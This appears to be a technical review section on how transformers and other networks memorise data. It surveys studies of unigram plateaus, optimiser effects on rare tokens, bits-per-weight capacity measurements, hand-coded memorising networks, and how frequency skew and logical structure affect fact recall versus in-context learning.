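Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain how a model leaves the unigram plateau. They reduce the transformer to a handful of parameters, two of which matter: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and how strongly the second layer looks for matches. In a finite sequence, both have small gradients that point towards the induction head, so the model has a direction to move in even though each parameter would seem useless without the other. For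 example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to its starting token after two steps, which makes the previous token a little informative by itself.

These gradients shrink as the sequences get longer, roughly as (log N)/N or 1/N for N tokens. This agrees with the near-stationary result, where the gradient disappears only for infinite sequences. The plateau should therefore lengthen in proportion to N/log N, becoming a little over three times as long when sequences grow from 256 to 1,024 tokens. This scaling held in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without the first feed-forward layer. Both were trained to predict only the token after the end of each sequence, and the formula is somewhat different for ordinary training at every position.

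A language model may also have shown a unigram plateau. Liu (2026), in *Unigram toy model is surprisingly rich*, calculates a unigram floor of 7.57 nats for a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens with Zipf frequencies. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the loss of a model trained at a high learning rate from the start began to fall more slowly at about 7.5. Liu only hypothesises that the two are connected, and the match is weak evidence without a comparison of the model's predictions with unigram frequencies.

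### Statistics or stored chains

Edelman and colleagues give the model a new chain for every sequence, so remembering old ones does not help. Gibson and colleagues instead draw all training sequences from a fixed set of K chains, each with ten possible tokens, as Park and colleagues did before them. The model can then use retrieval, which means storing the K bigram tables and using the context to recognise which one applies. Retrieval gives a lower training loss because recognising a known chain takes fewer tokens than estimating its table from scratch, but it fails on chains from outside the set.

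The unigram tally comes first for practically every K. What happens next depends on the number of chains:

| Number of training chains | After the unigram tally |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The model moves to stored chains without learning the bigram tally |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The model learns the bigram tally, then eventually replaces it with stored chains |
| Above about 7,000 | The model keeps the bigram tally |

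The two boundaries have different causes. The lower one depends on how quickly the model forms an induction head compared with how quickly it stores the chains. The time needed to form an induction head doesn't depend on K, but storing chains takes longer when there are more of them. Whichever mechanism predicts better first contributes more to the output and so receives more of the gradient, which leaves less for the other. To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, which raised the boundary by a factor of about two. They also made storage easier by giving the model each chain's identity, which raised the boundary by a factor of ten. With 94 chains, models that differed only in their random starting weights either learned the bigram tally fairly early or failed to learn it within 50,000 steps.

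The upper boundary of 7,000 tables probably reflects how much the model can store. A table for ten tokens has 90 free numbers, so 7,000 tables contain 630,000. In a simplified version of the storage mechanism, removing one hidden layer from the part that reads out the tables lowered the boundary by a factor of ten. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. The bigram tally lasts longer and longer as K approaches the boundary, and a second method of estimating the boundary gave about 5,000.

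Gibson and colleagues call the use of stored chains memorisation, but a model can do this without storing any training sequence. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, whether it counts as memorisation depends on the reference model. The stored tables are general knowledge about the source if the reference is the set of K chains, but memorisation if it is the wider distribution from which the researchers drew them. Either way, the experiment is about storing statistics, so its numerical boundaries don't carry over to random sequences, though the finding that speed and capacity both matter might.

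Something similar happens between single associations stored in the weights and copying from the context. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) train a two-layer transformer to complete pairs of tokens that have already appeared in the context, such as "Alan" and "Turing". A model can store the association in its weights, as in a bigram table, or use an induction head to find the previous "Alan" and copy what came after it. Only the second method works for rare names or for a text about Alan Baker.

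In their experiments the stored association came first, and it then slowed the induction head. Once the model predicts "Turing" confidently, the examples where this is right have almost no loss left and produce almost no gradient. Musat and colleagues prove that the gradient for the induction head falls to a fraction

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of its previous size, where f_r is the share of tokens that are rare and f_v is how often a common token has a partner other than its usual one. If both are 10 per cent, only 19 per cent of the gradient remains.

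Burstiness has the opposite effect. A word such as "Turing" tends to appear several times in a document or not at all. If the relevant pair appears b times in the context, the gradient for the induction head is b times as large, provided that irrelevant pairs greatly outnumber it. Natural text therefore contains both skewed associations, which delay learning to copy from the context, and repetition, which speeds it up. Sequences of independent, uniformly drawn tokens have neither, apart from chance repeats.

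The first formula holds in the limit of a fully learned association and a very large vocabulary, and the second in the limit of a very long context. The model is again an idealised transformer without feed-forward layers, and the analysis confines its weights to 28 interpretable directions. Musat and colleagues prove that a model starting within these directions stays there, but they have only experimental evidence that a model with ordinary random starting weights moves towards them.

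### Rare words and the choice of optimiser

The argument that common tokens move first assumed plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a small gradient changes only slightly at each step. Most language models are trained with other optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. The usual choice, Adam, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients can move almost as fast as the rest. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

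Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT2-Small, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and divided the training tokens into ten groups of roughly equal size, from the most common words to the rarest. With plain gradient descent on small random batches, the loss on the rarest group barely fell, whereas with Adam it fell in every group. Under Zipf's law, words that are individually rare together make up much of the text, so failing to learn them keeps the average loss high. By contrast, if 99 per cent of the data belongs to one of two classes, failing to learn the other class adds little to the average loss.

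Several experiments suggest that uneven frequencies are a cause of the gap between gradient descent and Adam. The gap also appeared when Kunstner and colleagues calculated the gradient from all the data at once, so rare words don't fall behind simply because random batches miss them. The two optimisers performed about equally well on images with equally common classes, but giving the classes Zipf-like frequencies produced the gap again. In another experiment, the labels had Zipf-like frequencies but no relation to the random inputs, so the model could only learn the label frequencies and memorise examples. Gradient descent again made less progress than Adam on rare labels.

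Gradient descent is slow here, but not permanently stuck. In an image experiment, it made almost no progress on half the data at first, but fit that half after much longer training. Kunstner and colleagues also note that imbalance alone is not enough to cause the slowdown. If the inputs are all at right angles to each other, the model learns each example separately and does not learn rare classes more slowly.

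A simplified problem shows why changing the step size can't solve this. Suppose each token has its own weight, and contributes to the loss the squared error of that weight multiplied by the token's frequency pₖ. After t steps with learning rate η, the error has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηpₖ)ᵗ. If η is much larger than 1/p₁, where p₁ is the frequency of the most common token, training becomes unstable. With η = 1/p₁ and 1,000 words whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, the most common word's error disappears in one step, but halving the rarest word's error takes 693 steps. Under sign descent, a word's frequency makes no difference. For cross-entropy, in an equally simple setting, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on a token falls as 1/(pₖt) under a continuous version of gradient descent. Under sign descent, they prove that it falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on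 frequency.

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, extend this to a full bigram table. Here the frequency of the previous token sets the speed at which each row improves. They assume that token frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, and that in every row the next-token frequencies, once sorted, do too. For a vocabulary of d tokens, the number of gradient descent steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value is roughly

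- d^α log(1/ε) if α is below 1,
- d^(1−ε) if α is exactly 1,
- (1/ε)^(α/(α−1)), whatever the size of the vocabulary, if α is above 1.

Zipf's law, where the exponent α is 1, is the worst case for a large vocabulary. With a larger exponent, a few common tokens account for most of the loss, and with a smaller one, the frequencies are more even. Under Zipf's law, sign descent with a well-chosen step size needs a number of steps proportional to √d, where d is the vocabulary size. If the vocabulary grows from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, halving the excess loss takes about 6 times as many steps with either gradient descent or sign descent. Reducing it to a tenth takes 23 times as many with gradient descent, but still about 6 times as many with sign descent. The predictions came close to the measured training curves for a bigram model of web text with a 32,000-token vocabulary. However, the theory uses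 squared error instead of cross-entropy and covers only the training loss.

The optimiser has less influence on the order in which a model learns unigrams, bigrams and longer patterns than on how long it takes to learn rare words. Varre and colleagues used Adam and still saw the plateaus, as did Edelman and colleagues with trigrams. The loss surface determines where the gradient vanishes, whichever optimiser is used. The optimiser alone can, however, delay the learning of rare words. If a model trained by plain gradient descent predicts common words well and rare ones badly, it may just need more training, and the failure doesn't show that it lacks the capacity to memorise.

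The preference for common items also applies to memorised facts. In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that stores arbitrary pairs, such as countries and their capitals, in a single d × d matrix. The pairs appear in training with power-law frequencies (exposure skew), and the exponent α must be above 1. They compare gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of the directions in a matrix update. After one step on unlimited data, gradient descent has stored about the d^(1/(2α)) most frequent pairs, and Muon about the top d^(1+1/(2α)). With d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, that is roughly 10 pairs for gradient descent and 10,000 for Muon, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

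Muon's advantage disappears when each step uses only a small batch of examples, because neither optimiser can reliably store pairs too rare to appear in the batch. The advantage is also temporary in a simplified analysis of longer training, where both methods approach the same maximum of about d² pairs at similar rates once gradient descent has stored about d pairs.

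## Experiments on uniformly random sequences

Once a model has learned the token frequencies, it can lower its training loss on uniformly random sequences only by memorising them. Researchers therefore use random data to study memorisation by itself, at first to observe it and later to measure how many bits a network can store.

### An early version of the argument

In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs to output the middle token of a sequence, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. LSTMs are an older type of sequence model that reads one token at a time. When the words were drawn uniformly at random, the networks were perfect on sequences of 10 tokens but no better than chance on sequences of 20 or more. Raising the number of hidden units from 50 to 800 didn't help. Liu and colleagues conjectured that a model trained on text can start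 by counting frequent words or phrases, whereas a model trained on uniform data has "only one path to success: true memorization".

"Memorization" here means holding on to a token from the current input. A network that learns to do this can do it on new sequences without storing anything about its training set. In theory, the network could also lower its loss in this task by learning only that the answer is somewhere in the input. It could then pick at random among the 10 tokens, which would cut its loss from 9.21 to 2.30 nats. The argument is stronger when the model has to predict a new random token, because the input contains no clue to the answer.

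### Watching models memorise random strings

Speicher and colleagues ran the main experiments on uniformly random sequences in 2024. They trained language models on a single random string, usually for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The strings were 16 to 1,024 letters long and used alphabets of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters. The models came from the Pythia, Phi and Llama-2 families and had between 70 million and 13 billion weights. Most had already been trained on ordinary text. Random strings were useful because the models could not have seen them before and the researchers could control every property of the data.

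The models learned in two phases. In the first, which Speicher and colleagues call the guessing phase, a model learned to put all its probability on the letters in use. Its accuracy rose to that of a random guess, which is 50 per cent for two letters and 4 per cent for 26, and then stalled. Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B reached this plateau, which the loss floors predict for uniform data, after about eight epochs. Their predictions were then spread as evenly as possible over the alphabet and closely matched the true distribution of the letters. In the second, the memorisation phase, the predictions became more certain and accuracy climbed towards 100 per cent.

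The Llama-2 models skipped the guessing phase. Before any training on the string, they could already infer from about 100 letters of context which letters were in use. When the "letters" were tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, Llama-2-13B went through a guessing phase like the other models. The absence of this phase therefore doesn't mean that a model has bypassed the statistics, since it may be inferring them from the context.

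The models memorised individual tokens in a more or less random order. In pretrained models, a token's position in the string barely correlated with the epoch in which the model first predicted it correctly. Early in the second phase, models often forgot tokens they had already learned. A test for long verbatim passages would miss much of this partial memorisation, as it would in the earlier example of labels scattered at random.

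#### Why strings with more letters were faster to memorise

Strings with larger alphabets are harder to guess, but the models memorised them in fewer epochs. They finished the 13- and 26-letter strings first, and Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B hadn't fully memorised the two- and four-letter strings after 100 epochs. To check whether alphabet size was responsible, Speicher and colleagues kept all 26 letters but made "a" more common, lowering the entropy to match the smaller alphabets. The results were very similar to those for the smaller alphabets, so the entropy of the letter frequencies seems to matter more than the number of letters.

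Speicher and colleagues suggest that this has to do with how many preceding letters it takes to identify a place in the string. In a string of 1,024 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, a given run of three letters has about a 94 per cent chance of occurring nowhere else. With a two-letter alphabet, a run must be 14 letters long to be as distinctive. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in another test they made each letter a better clue to the next one while keeping all letters equally common. The models guessed better in the first phase, but the second phase took about as long as before.

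The gradient may also contribute. At the end of the guessing phase, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is −0.5 for two letters and −0.96 for 26, so each step pushes that score harder with the larger alphabet.

The more compressible strings took longer to memorise, and Speicher and colleagues conclude that this rules out compression as a model of how networks store strings. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment measured speed in a model with ample spare capacity. The string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet contains about 4,800 bits, while Pythia-1B has a billion weights. A network that was nearly full might behave differently.

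#### How much context the models needed

Speicher and colleagues tested what a model uses to recall a token by keeping the letters just before it and replacing everything earlier with new random letters. From about epoch 30, Pythia-1B could recall nearly all of a string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet using prefixes less than 5 to 10 per cent as long as the string, or at most about 100 letters. Recall required longer prefixes when the alphabet was smaller, and the required length fell with further training.

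The models still needed earlier text, but not its exact letters. Accuracy fell if the replacement was one repeated letter, and fell drastically if there was no earlier text. Making the replacement longer or shorter than the original made little difference. The models apparently combined a statistic from the context with something like a stored n-gram table, using the distant context to tell which letters were in use and the nearby letters to find their place.

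Not all models work this way. GPT-2 and OPT, two older families that assign a separate code to each position, relied much more on a token's position in the string. Models not previously trained on text also needed more than a short prefix. Speicher and colleagues suspect that models learn to favour recent tokens when they train on text.

The difficulty of a string depended mainly on how many of its tokens were independent draws. Cutting a string of 1,024 letters into as many as 64 pieces hardly changed how fast the models memorised it. When a short random string was repeated many times, only its length mattered, because the models could copy the repeats from the context. Practice also sped up memorisation. Pythia-1B took 29 epochs to reach 99 per cent accuracy on its first 26-letter string, but only eight after it had memorised 15 others, though it had forgotten many of those by then.

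These experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. They examined how memorisation proceeds when a model has plenty of capacity to memorise, and researchers have since investigated how much capacity models have.

### How many bits fit into a weight

In 2025, Morris and colleagues measured how much small networks can store by training them on more random data than they could hold. Each token was a uniform draw from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. The networks used the GPT-2 design, with one to eight layers and between about 100,000 and 20 million weights. They trained from random weights for a million steps, in batches of 2,048 sequences.

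With the uniform distribution as the reference model, their measure of memorisation becomes, for N sequences,

bits stored = 704 N − total loss on the N sequences in bits.

Morris and colleagues repeated the calculation with larger and larger datasets, and took the highest total for each network as its capacity.

Small datasets fitted completely, so at first the total grew in step with the data. Then it levelled off. One network had 6.86 million weights and a capacity of 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 complete sequences. With ten times as many sequences, the same 25.1 million bits come to only 1.1 bits per token. The loss is then 6.86 nats, compared with 7.62 for a uniform guess. In general, if the capacity is C bits and there are more than enough tokens T to fill it, the lowest loss the network reaches is about

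ln V − (C ln 2)/T.

With more data, the network's predictions get closer to a uniform guess. We can't tell from the total amount stored whether a full network stores some sequences whole or a little of each.

A network can't hold more information about its data than its weights contain, so a plateau has to appear. With 16-bit weights, the limit is 16 bits per weight. The measured plateau was much lower, at about 3.6 bits per weight, and was similar across model sizes. It ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 across the 16 network shapes that Morris and colleagues list, and averaged 3.5. Switching to 32-bit weights raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

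Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best weights. Too little training can also lower the figures. In one series of runs, a network stored about the same total for most dataset sizes, but roughly 18 per cent less with four million sequences and 45 per cent less with eight million. It was trained on each of those eight million sequences only about 250 times, and Morris and colleagues expected the total to keep rising with more training.

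At this rate, in the earlier example with a thousand-word vocabulary, a model would need about 1.2 million weights to store the labels required to reach a loss of 3.89 nats on a million uniform tokens. The frequency and phrase tables that give the same loss on the skewed text would fit into about 8,000 weights.

### Why another experiment found 0.8 bits

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method and measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per weight, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. They were studying grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones, and wanted to compare how quickly small transformers could memorise with how quickly the same networks learned a rule of arithmetic. To measure capacity, they replaced the arithmetic with random inputs and random labels.

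| | The 3.6-bit experiment | The 0.8-bit experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Every token in a sequence of 64 | One label after four random tokens |
| Possible tokens | 2,048 (11 bits each) | 115 (6.8 bits each) |
| Weights in the model | About 100,000 to 20 million | 5,550 to 20,658 |
| Longest training | 1 million steps, 2,048 sequences at a time | 5,000 epochs, or about 95,000 steps, 512 examples at a time |
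| Precision of the weights | 16-bit | 32-bit |

Song and Ye also trained with two settings that hinder memorisation. Weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent at each step, so a weight that received no new gradient would lose half its size in 693 steps, and the network had to keep relearning whatever it had stored. Dropout switched off a random 20 per cent of units during training, which forced the network to store its labels redundantly.

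Training time probably contributes too. Song and Ye measured how long networks took to reach 99 per cent accuracy on random labels. If f is the number of bits in the dataset divided by the network's estimated capacity, their results roughly follow

epochs needed ≈ 12 e^(11.1 f).

By this formula, a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. A limit of 5,000 epochs is enough only for datasets that fill up to about 54 per cent of the capacity. The formula was fitted only to networks that reached 99 per cent in time, which leaves out about a quarter of the runs. By comparison, the network with 6.86 million weights in the 3.6-bit experiment was trained on each sequence about 57,000 times when the dataset just filled its capacity.

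Precision can't explain the gap, because Song and Ye used the more precise format. Size probably doesn't explain it either, since the smallest network in the 3.6-bit experiment, with about 80,000 weights, reached 3.9 bits per weight, although Song and Ye's networks were even smaller. When Song and Ye varied the weight decay in other experiments, they kept 0.785 as the reference value and did not measure the capacity again, so their results don't show how much of the gap each setting causes.

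The two figures are compatible because Song and Ye define capacity for a fixed type of network and a fixed way of training it, and say that their measurement is not an upper limit for the architecture. Other setups give different numbers. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around 2 bits per weight by Allen-Zhu and Li, and *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) also found about 2 bits for a simple network that learned a table of random bits. The figure of 3.6 bits is therefore not a constant that applies to every network regardless of its training.

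### Writing the weights by hand

A capacity figure doesn't explain how the weights store anything. To investigate this, two researchers tried in July 2026 to write the weights of a memorising network themselves. They reasoned that anyone who understands how a network stores facts should be able to build one without gradient descent.

Each fact in these experiments consists of two input tokens and a label. A program picks the token pairs at random and divides them equally among the labels, so learning how often each label occurs doesn't help a network predict the label for a given pair.

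They first tested which parts of a one-layer transformer matter for this task. They trained versions with and without each part, and searched for the largest number of facts that each version could learn without a mistake. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) mattered most, and adding it raised the number of facts by 60 to 373 per cent. Ordinary attention did worse than a fixed rule that gives both tokens equal weight, even though ordinary attention can imitate that rule. The difference must therefore come from how hard the network is to train.

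Another researcher then found a more direct example of a network that could store more facts than it learned through gradient descent. One version of the network never learned more than 504 facts in training, but it got 672 right after the researcher copied in the weights of a similar network that had learned all 672.

#### How the hand-coded network works

The hand-coded network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron adds a weight for the first token to a weight for the second, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each label has a set of neurons, and these sets overlap. The researchers choose the weights so that, for every fact, all the correct label's neurons are off and as many others as possible are on. Each neuron that is on lowers the score of every label it belongs to. The correct label therefore scores zero, and a wrong label scores below zero unless all its neurons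 are also off.

Suppose a neuron has to stay off for the pairs (k, m), (k, r), (b, r) and (c, d). The most frequent first token is k and the most frequent second token is r, so each gets a weight of −1. Neither token appears in (c, d), so c and d get 0. All other tokens get 1. The sums for the four pairs are 0, −2, 0 and 0, and the neuron stays off for all of them. For an unrelated pair such as (b, m), the sum is 2 and the neuron switches on. However, it also stays off for (k, d), which isn't on the list. If too many such accidents coincide, a wrong label ties with the correct one, which limits how many facts the network can store.

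The method does count tokens, but the counts reflect chance patterns in one particular set of facts, so this is still memorisation.

#### How close it comes to a trained network

When 90 per cent accuracy was required, the hand-coded networks stored about 9.7 times fewer facts than trained networks of the same size. A hybrid with hand-coded input weights and trained output weights stored about 3.5 times fewer. In both cases the number of facts grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, as it did for trained networks. When every answer had to be right, the fully hand-coded networks stored about 27 times fewer facts than trained ones at one size, and the gap widened as the networks grew.

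The trained networks also seem to work differently, since they appear to identify a fact by which neurons are on, not by which are off. Matching their capacity would therefore not prove that anyone understood them. One of the two researchers later reported that AI agents had found hand-coded weights that stored about as many facts as trained ones, but the researcher had not finished checking the result.

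The size of the gap depends on the task and the construction. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, the best hand-made weights held 1.58 bits each, compared with about 2 in the trained network. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, use a formula that works for any set of facts. Each fact links a key vector k, such as one for "France", to a value vector v, such as one for "Paris". Two random matrices A and G turn the key into a list of features,

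φ(k) = (Ak) ⊙ (Gk),

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The output matrix is the average of v φ(k)ᵀ over all facts. When a stored key comes in, its features match their own stored copy strongly and the others only weakly, so the output points mostly towards the right value.

For F facts, this network needs a number of weights proportional to F log F. No method can beat this rate, because it takes log F bits to pick one value out of F. Trained networks hold roughly 6 to 10 times as much per weight. Garcia and colleagues also placed a version inside a transformer that fits the output matrix to the particular facts, and it came within a factor of three of trained networks. The rate holds for vectors that point evenly in all directions, and they find that the less even vectors of real language models lower the capacity.

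### From random sequences to text

Some of these findings apply directly to text. Passwords, cryptographic keys and phone numbers look much like random strings, and they turn up in training data. Speicher and colleagues tested this case by placing random strings among passages from Wikipedia. The models went through the same two phases, and lower-entropy strings again took longer to memorise. Memorisation slowed as the share of ordinary text increased, but the models could improve on that text while memorising the strings. However, the random string in these tests appeared at every training step, and few private details are repeated that often.

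The rule that higher-entropy strings are memorised faster is hard to apply to ordinary sentences. Speicher and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to estimate the entropy of a particular piece of text. Their comparison also varied entropy in strings of independent letters, whereas the words in a sentence depend on each other.

The capacity figures set a rough limit on what a language model could have memorised. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold at most about 0.002 bits per training token on average. That still leaves room for a great deal of verbatim text, because the total of 29 billion bits would be enough to store 2.6 billion random tokens at 11 bits each. We can't tell from this calculation how much of the capacity a model uses for verbatim text, since the same weights also have to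 store what it has learned about language in general. To measure the two separately on text, Morris and colleagues needed a second language model as the reference.

Uniformly random data also gives a network nothing to learn except the sequences themselves, so these experiments can't show whether it would still memorise if it could learn word frequencies or phrases instead. The hand-coded network is an extreme case because its last layer has no biases, which would be the most convenient place to store word frequencies.

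## Experiments that add skew or structure

Researchers test whether a network memorises less when it has something easier to learn by changing one property of random data and keeping the rest the same. Most of the apparent conflict between their results disappears when we distinguish exposure skew from target skew, and low average loss from exact recall of every item.

### Repeating some facts more often than others

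Basareh and colleagues tested exposure skew under the strictest definition of success, exact recall of every fact. For each set of facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn the whole set. A transformer's width is how many numbers it uses to represent a token, and the number of weights in each layer grows with the square of the width. Each set contained between 45 and 49,920 of the three-part facts described earlier, with three relations and random answers. A network passed if it got every fact right for 50 training steps in a row within 40,000 steps.

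When every fact appeared once per step, the necessary width grew with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

width ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

The average width needed was 3.3 for 45 facts and 19 for 49,920, so about a thousand times as many facts needed a network less than six times as wide. Width understates the network's size, because the network also stores a vector for each entity's token, and at the largest size these vectors make up 99 per cent of the weights. Counting all the weights, the networks stored just over 2 bits per weight at the larger sizes, in line with some earlier estimates. The width needed also depends on how many entities and relations the facts involve. A width of 6 was enough for 9,216 facts about 9,216 entities and one relation, but the same number of facts about 144 entities and 64 relations needed a width of 46, probably because there were far fewer entity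 vectors to hold the information.

In the skewed version, the most common facts appeared thousands of times per step and the rarest appeared once. Basareh and colleagues tested up to 12,480 facts, because the batches became too large beyond that. The necessary width grew much as it did on the uniform data.

Skewing how often facts appear helps little when every fact must be right. With 12,480 facts about 4,160 entities, each answer is a random choice among 4,160, so the whole set contains about 150,000 bits however often each fact appears. Success also depends on the rarest facts. Under the rule that sets the number of repetitions, each training step contains about 132,000 examples, and the most common tenth of the facts supply 73 per cent of them. A network that had learned only those facts would answer most of the examples correctly and have a much lower loss than an untrained one, but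 it would still be missing 90 per cent of the facts.

The skew gives the rarest fact less influence on the average gradient, because that fact supplies only one example in 132,000 instead of one in 12,480. This could make the task harder, but the rarest fact still appears at every step, up to 40,000 times in all, and the networks were trained with Adam, which partly makes up for small gradients. In real text, a rare fact might appear only a handful of times. The experiment shows that exposure skew doesn't reduce the amount a network must store, but it can't show how much harm the skew does when rare facts appear so few times.

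### Facts that follow from other facts

Basareh and colleagues also added two kinds of logical structure. In one dataset every relation was symmetric, so if Ann was Bob's sibling, Bob was also Ann's. In the other, a two-hop rule combined the first two relations into the third, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". Unlike repetition, these rules reduce the amount of information in the facts. A network that applies the symmetry rule needs to store only one fact from each pair, and one that applies the two-hop rule can work out the third relation from the other two, at least in principle.

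The structured facts did require less network width than random facts in sets of 360 or more, but the widths were similar for the three smallest sets. Success again meant exact recall of every fact, and each fact appeared equally often, so neither a looser test nor skewed exposure can explain the advantage.

But the advantage appeared only after an unusually thorough search for good training settings. Each search tried 60 combinations for each of two learning-rate schedules, varying the learning rate, how far and how fast it fell, and the weight decay. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies had done, symmetric and two-hop facts needed the same width as random ones. The required width also grew much faster, roughly in proportion to N^0.75. A network may therefore have the capacity to use a regularity but not learn to use it in training,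 so poor tuning is a possible explanation when an experiment finds no benefit from structure.

Smaller networks are also only indirect evidence that training found the rules. Training included all the facts, so the experiment measures compression rather than prediction. A more direct test would train the network on the fact that Ann is Bob's sibling, leave out the fact that Bob is Ann's, and check whether the network predicts it.

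### Why skew can make the loss fall faster

Exposure skew looks much more helpful if success means a low loss. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 400,000 fictional people. Each profile had six attributes, such as date of birth, university and employer, which a program turned into sentences using 50 templates per attribute. Everyone was equally likely to appear in one version of the data, while in others the frequencies followed power laws with different amounts of skew.

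The validation loss fell towards its minimum as a power of the amount of training data when sampling was skewed, and fell faster with greater skew, but it didn't follow a power law when sampling was uniform. The contrast was clearer when Pan and colleagues varied the size of the model. The loss fell gradually with model size under skewed sampling, whereas under uniform sampling it stayed almost flat until the model reached a critical size, then dropped sharply and levelled off again.

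A short calculation explains the power laws. Suppose the k-th most common piece of knowledge has a probability proportional to k^(−1/α), where α is between 0 and 1 and a smaller α means more skew. A piece whose probability is far below 1/N will probably not appear among N training examples. The model can therefore learn roughly the N^α most common pieces, and the pieces it has missed have a total probability of about

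Σ k^(−1/α) over k > N^α ∝ N^−(1−α).

Four times as much data halves the excess loss if α is 0.5, but removes only about a quarter of it if α is 0.8. Similarly, a model with room for only the C most common pieces misses a total probability proportional to C^−(1/α−1), so doubling the capacity halves the excess loss if α is 0.5. Pan and colleagues prove these rates for idealised models of factual knowledge. They also prove an upper bound for data that include grammar, in which the part of the excess due to grammar shrinks as 1/N, faster than the part due to facts. This fits their observation that the loss at first fell for common and rare people alike, and then improved for the common ones before the rare ones.

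The theory doesn't cover uniform sampling, because its process for generating knowledge can't produce equal frequencies. The paper suggests, after the fact, that the loss stays flat at first because no person appears more often than the others, and then falls quickly because a larger model learns some attributes of most people at once. If a model filled its capacity with one complete profile after another, its loss on uniform data would fall steadily with size. The flat stretch must therefore come from how networks learn or allocate their capacity, not from the amount of information in the data.

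Loss can fall faster on skewed data without the model learning more facts. Suppose two models each learn the profiles of 40,000 of the 400,000 people. If everyone is equally common, the profiles learned by the first model cover 10 per cent of the mentions in new text. If frequencies follow Zipf's law and the second model has learned the most common people, its profiles cover 83 per cent. The second model has a much lower loss because the 360,000 people it hasn't learned are rarely mentioned and so count for little in the average.

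In Pan and colleagues' accuracy tests, models of each size failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, even after enough training, though the threshold was lower for larger models. Pan and colleagues conclude that skewed data can still be an advantage because it leads a model to prioritise some facts over others. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict typical text, where frequently mentioned people matter more. It doesn't apply to a test like Basareh and colleagues', where the rarest fact counts as much as the most common. The two studies are therefore compatible. Skewed exposure changes which facts a model with limited capacity learns first, and learning the common ones lowers the average loss more.

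### Memorising common items and reading rare ones from the context

A model doesn't always have to store a rare item, since the answer may be in its input. Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied this in an influential early experiment, reported in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They showed a transformer eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label it had to predict. In most sequences, the ninth character and its label appeared three times among the first eight, so the transformer could copy the label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so memorising the labels worked too.

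Two tests distinguished the use of memory from the use of context. In the first, the context contained no example of a familiar character, so the transformer could label it only from memory. In the second, two characters it had never seen were labelled 0 and 1, so it had to rely on the context. The transformer succeeded if it was accurate in both tests. It had seen some kinds of character more often than others, and because each kind had its own label, some target labels were also more common.

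With 12,800 equally common kinds of character, the transformer learned to use the context and memorised almost nothing. Greater skew in the characters' frequencies improved its memory for the ten most common ones and reduced its use of the context. At a Zipf exponent of about 1, it did well on both the context test and the memory test. But at every exponent, its accuracy in the memory test stayed at chance for characters outside the top ten.

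Skew therefore gave the transformer a few items that appeared often enough to memorise, while the many rare items still made it useful to read the context. It didn't replace memorisation with general statistics. In other runs, where all characters were equally common, the transformer copied more and memorised less when more of the sequences repeated the right answer. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks of the same size never learned to use the context, even on such data.

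An exponent of 1 is close to that of word frequencies in natural language, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up. A follow-up from November 2026, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* by Russin, Kim and colleagues, supports this warning. They trained transformers to answer which of two items ranks higher. The training data contained 100 rankings of the same items, each with its own cue, and some rankings were more common than others. One test asked about familiar items without useful context. The other asked about new items and supplied facts such as "A is above B" and "B is above C", from which the transformer had to work out the answer step by step.

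More skew again improved answers from memory and weakened answers from context, but this time the same transformers did well on both tests at exponents between 2 and 4. With 100 rankings, the most common ranking makes up 61 to 92 per cent of the training data at those exponents. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, the most common character made up only 10 per cent at an exponent of 1. Both experiments show that a moderate skew can support answering from memory and from context, but neither shows that natural language has the ideal amount of skew.

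Russin and colleagues also found that transformers recall facts less accurately when there are more of them and when they contradict each other. They trained transformers further on one to ten rankings. As the number of rankings grew, accuracy from memory fell more steeply when the rankings put the same items in different orders than when each ranking had its own items. The number of facts in a dataset therefore isn't enough to predict how hard the dataset is to memorise.

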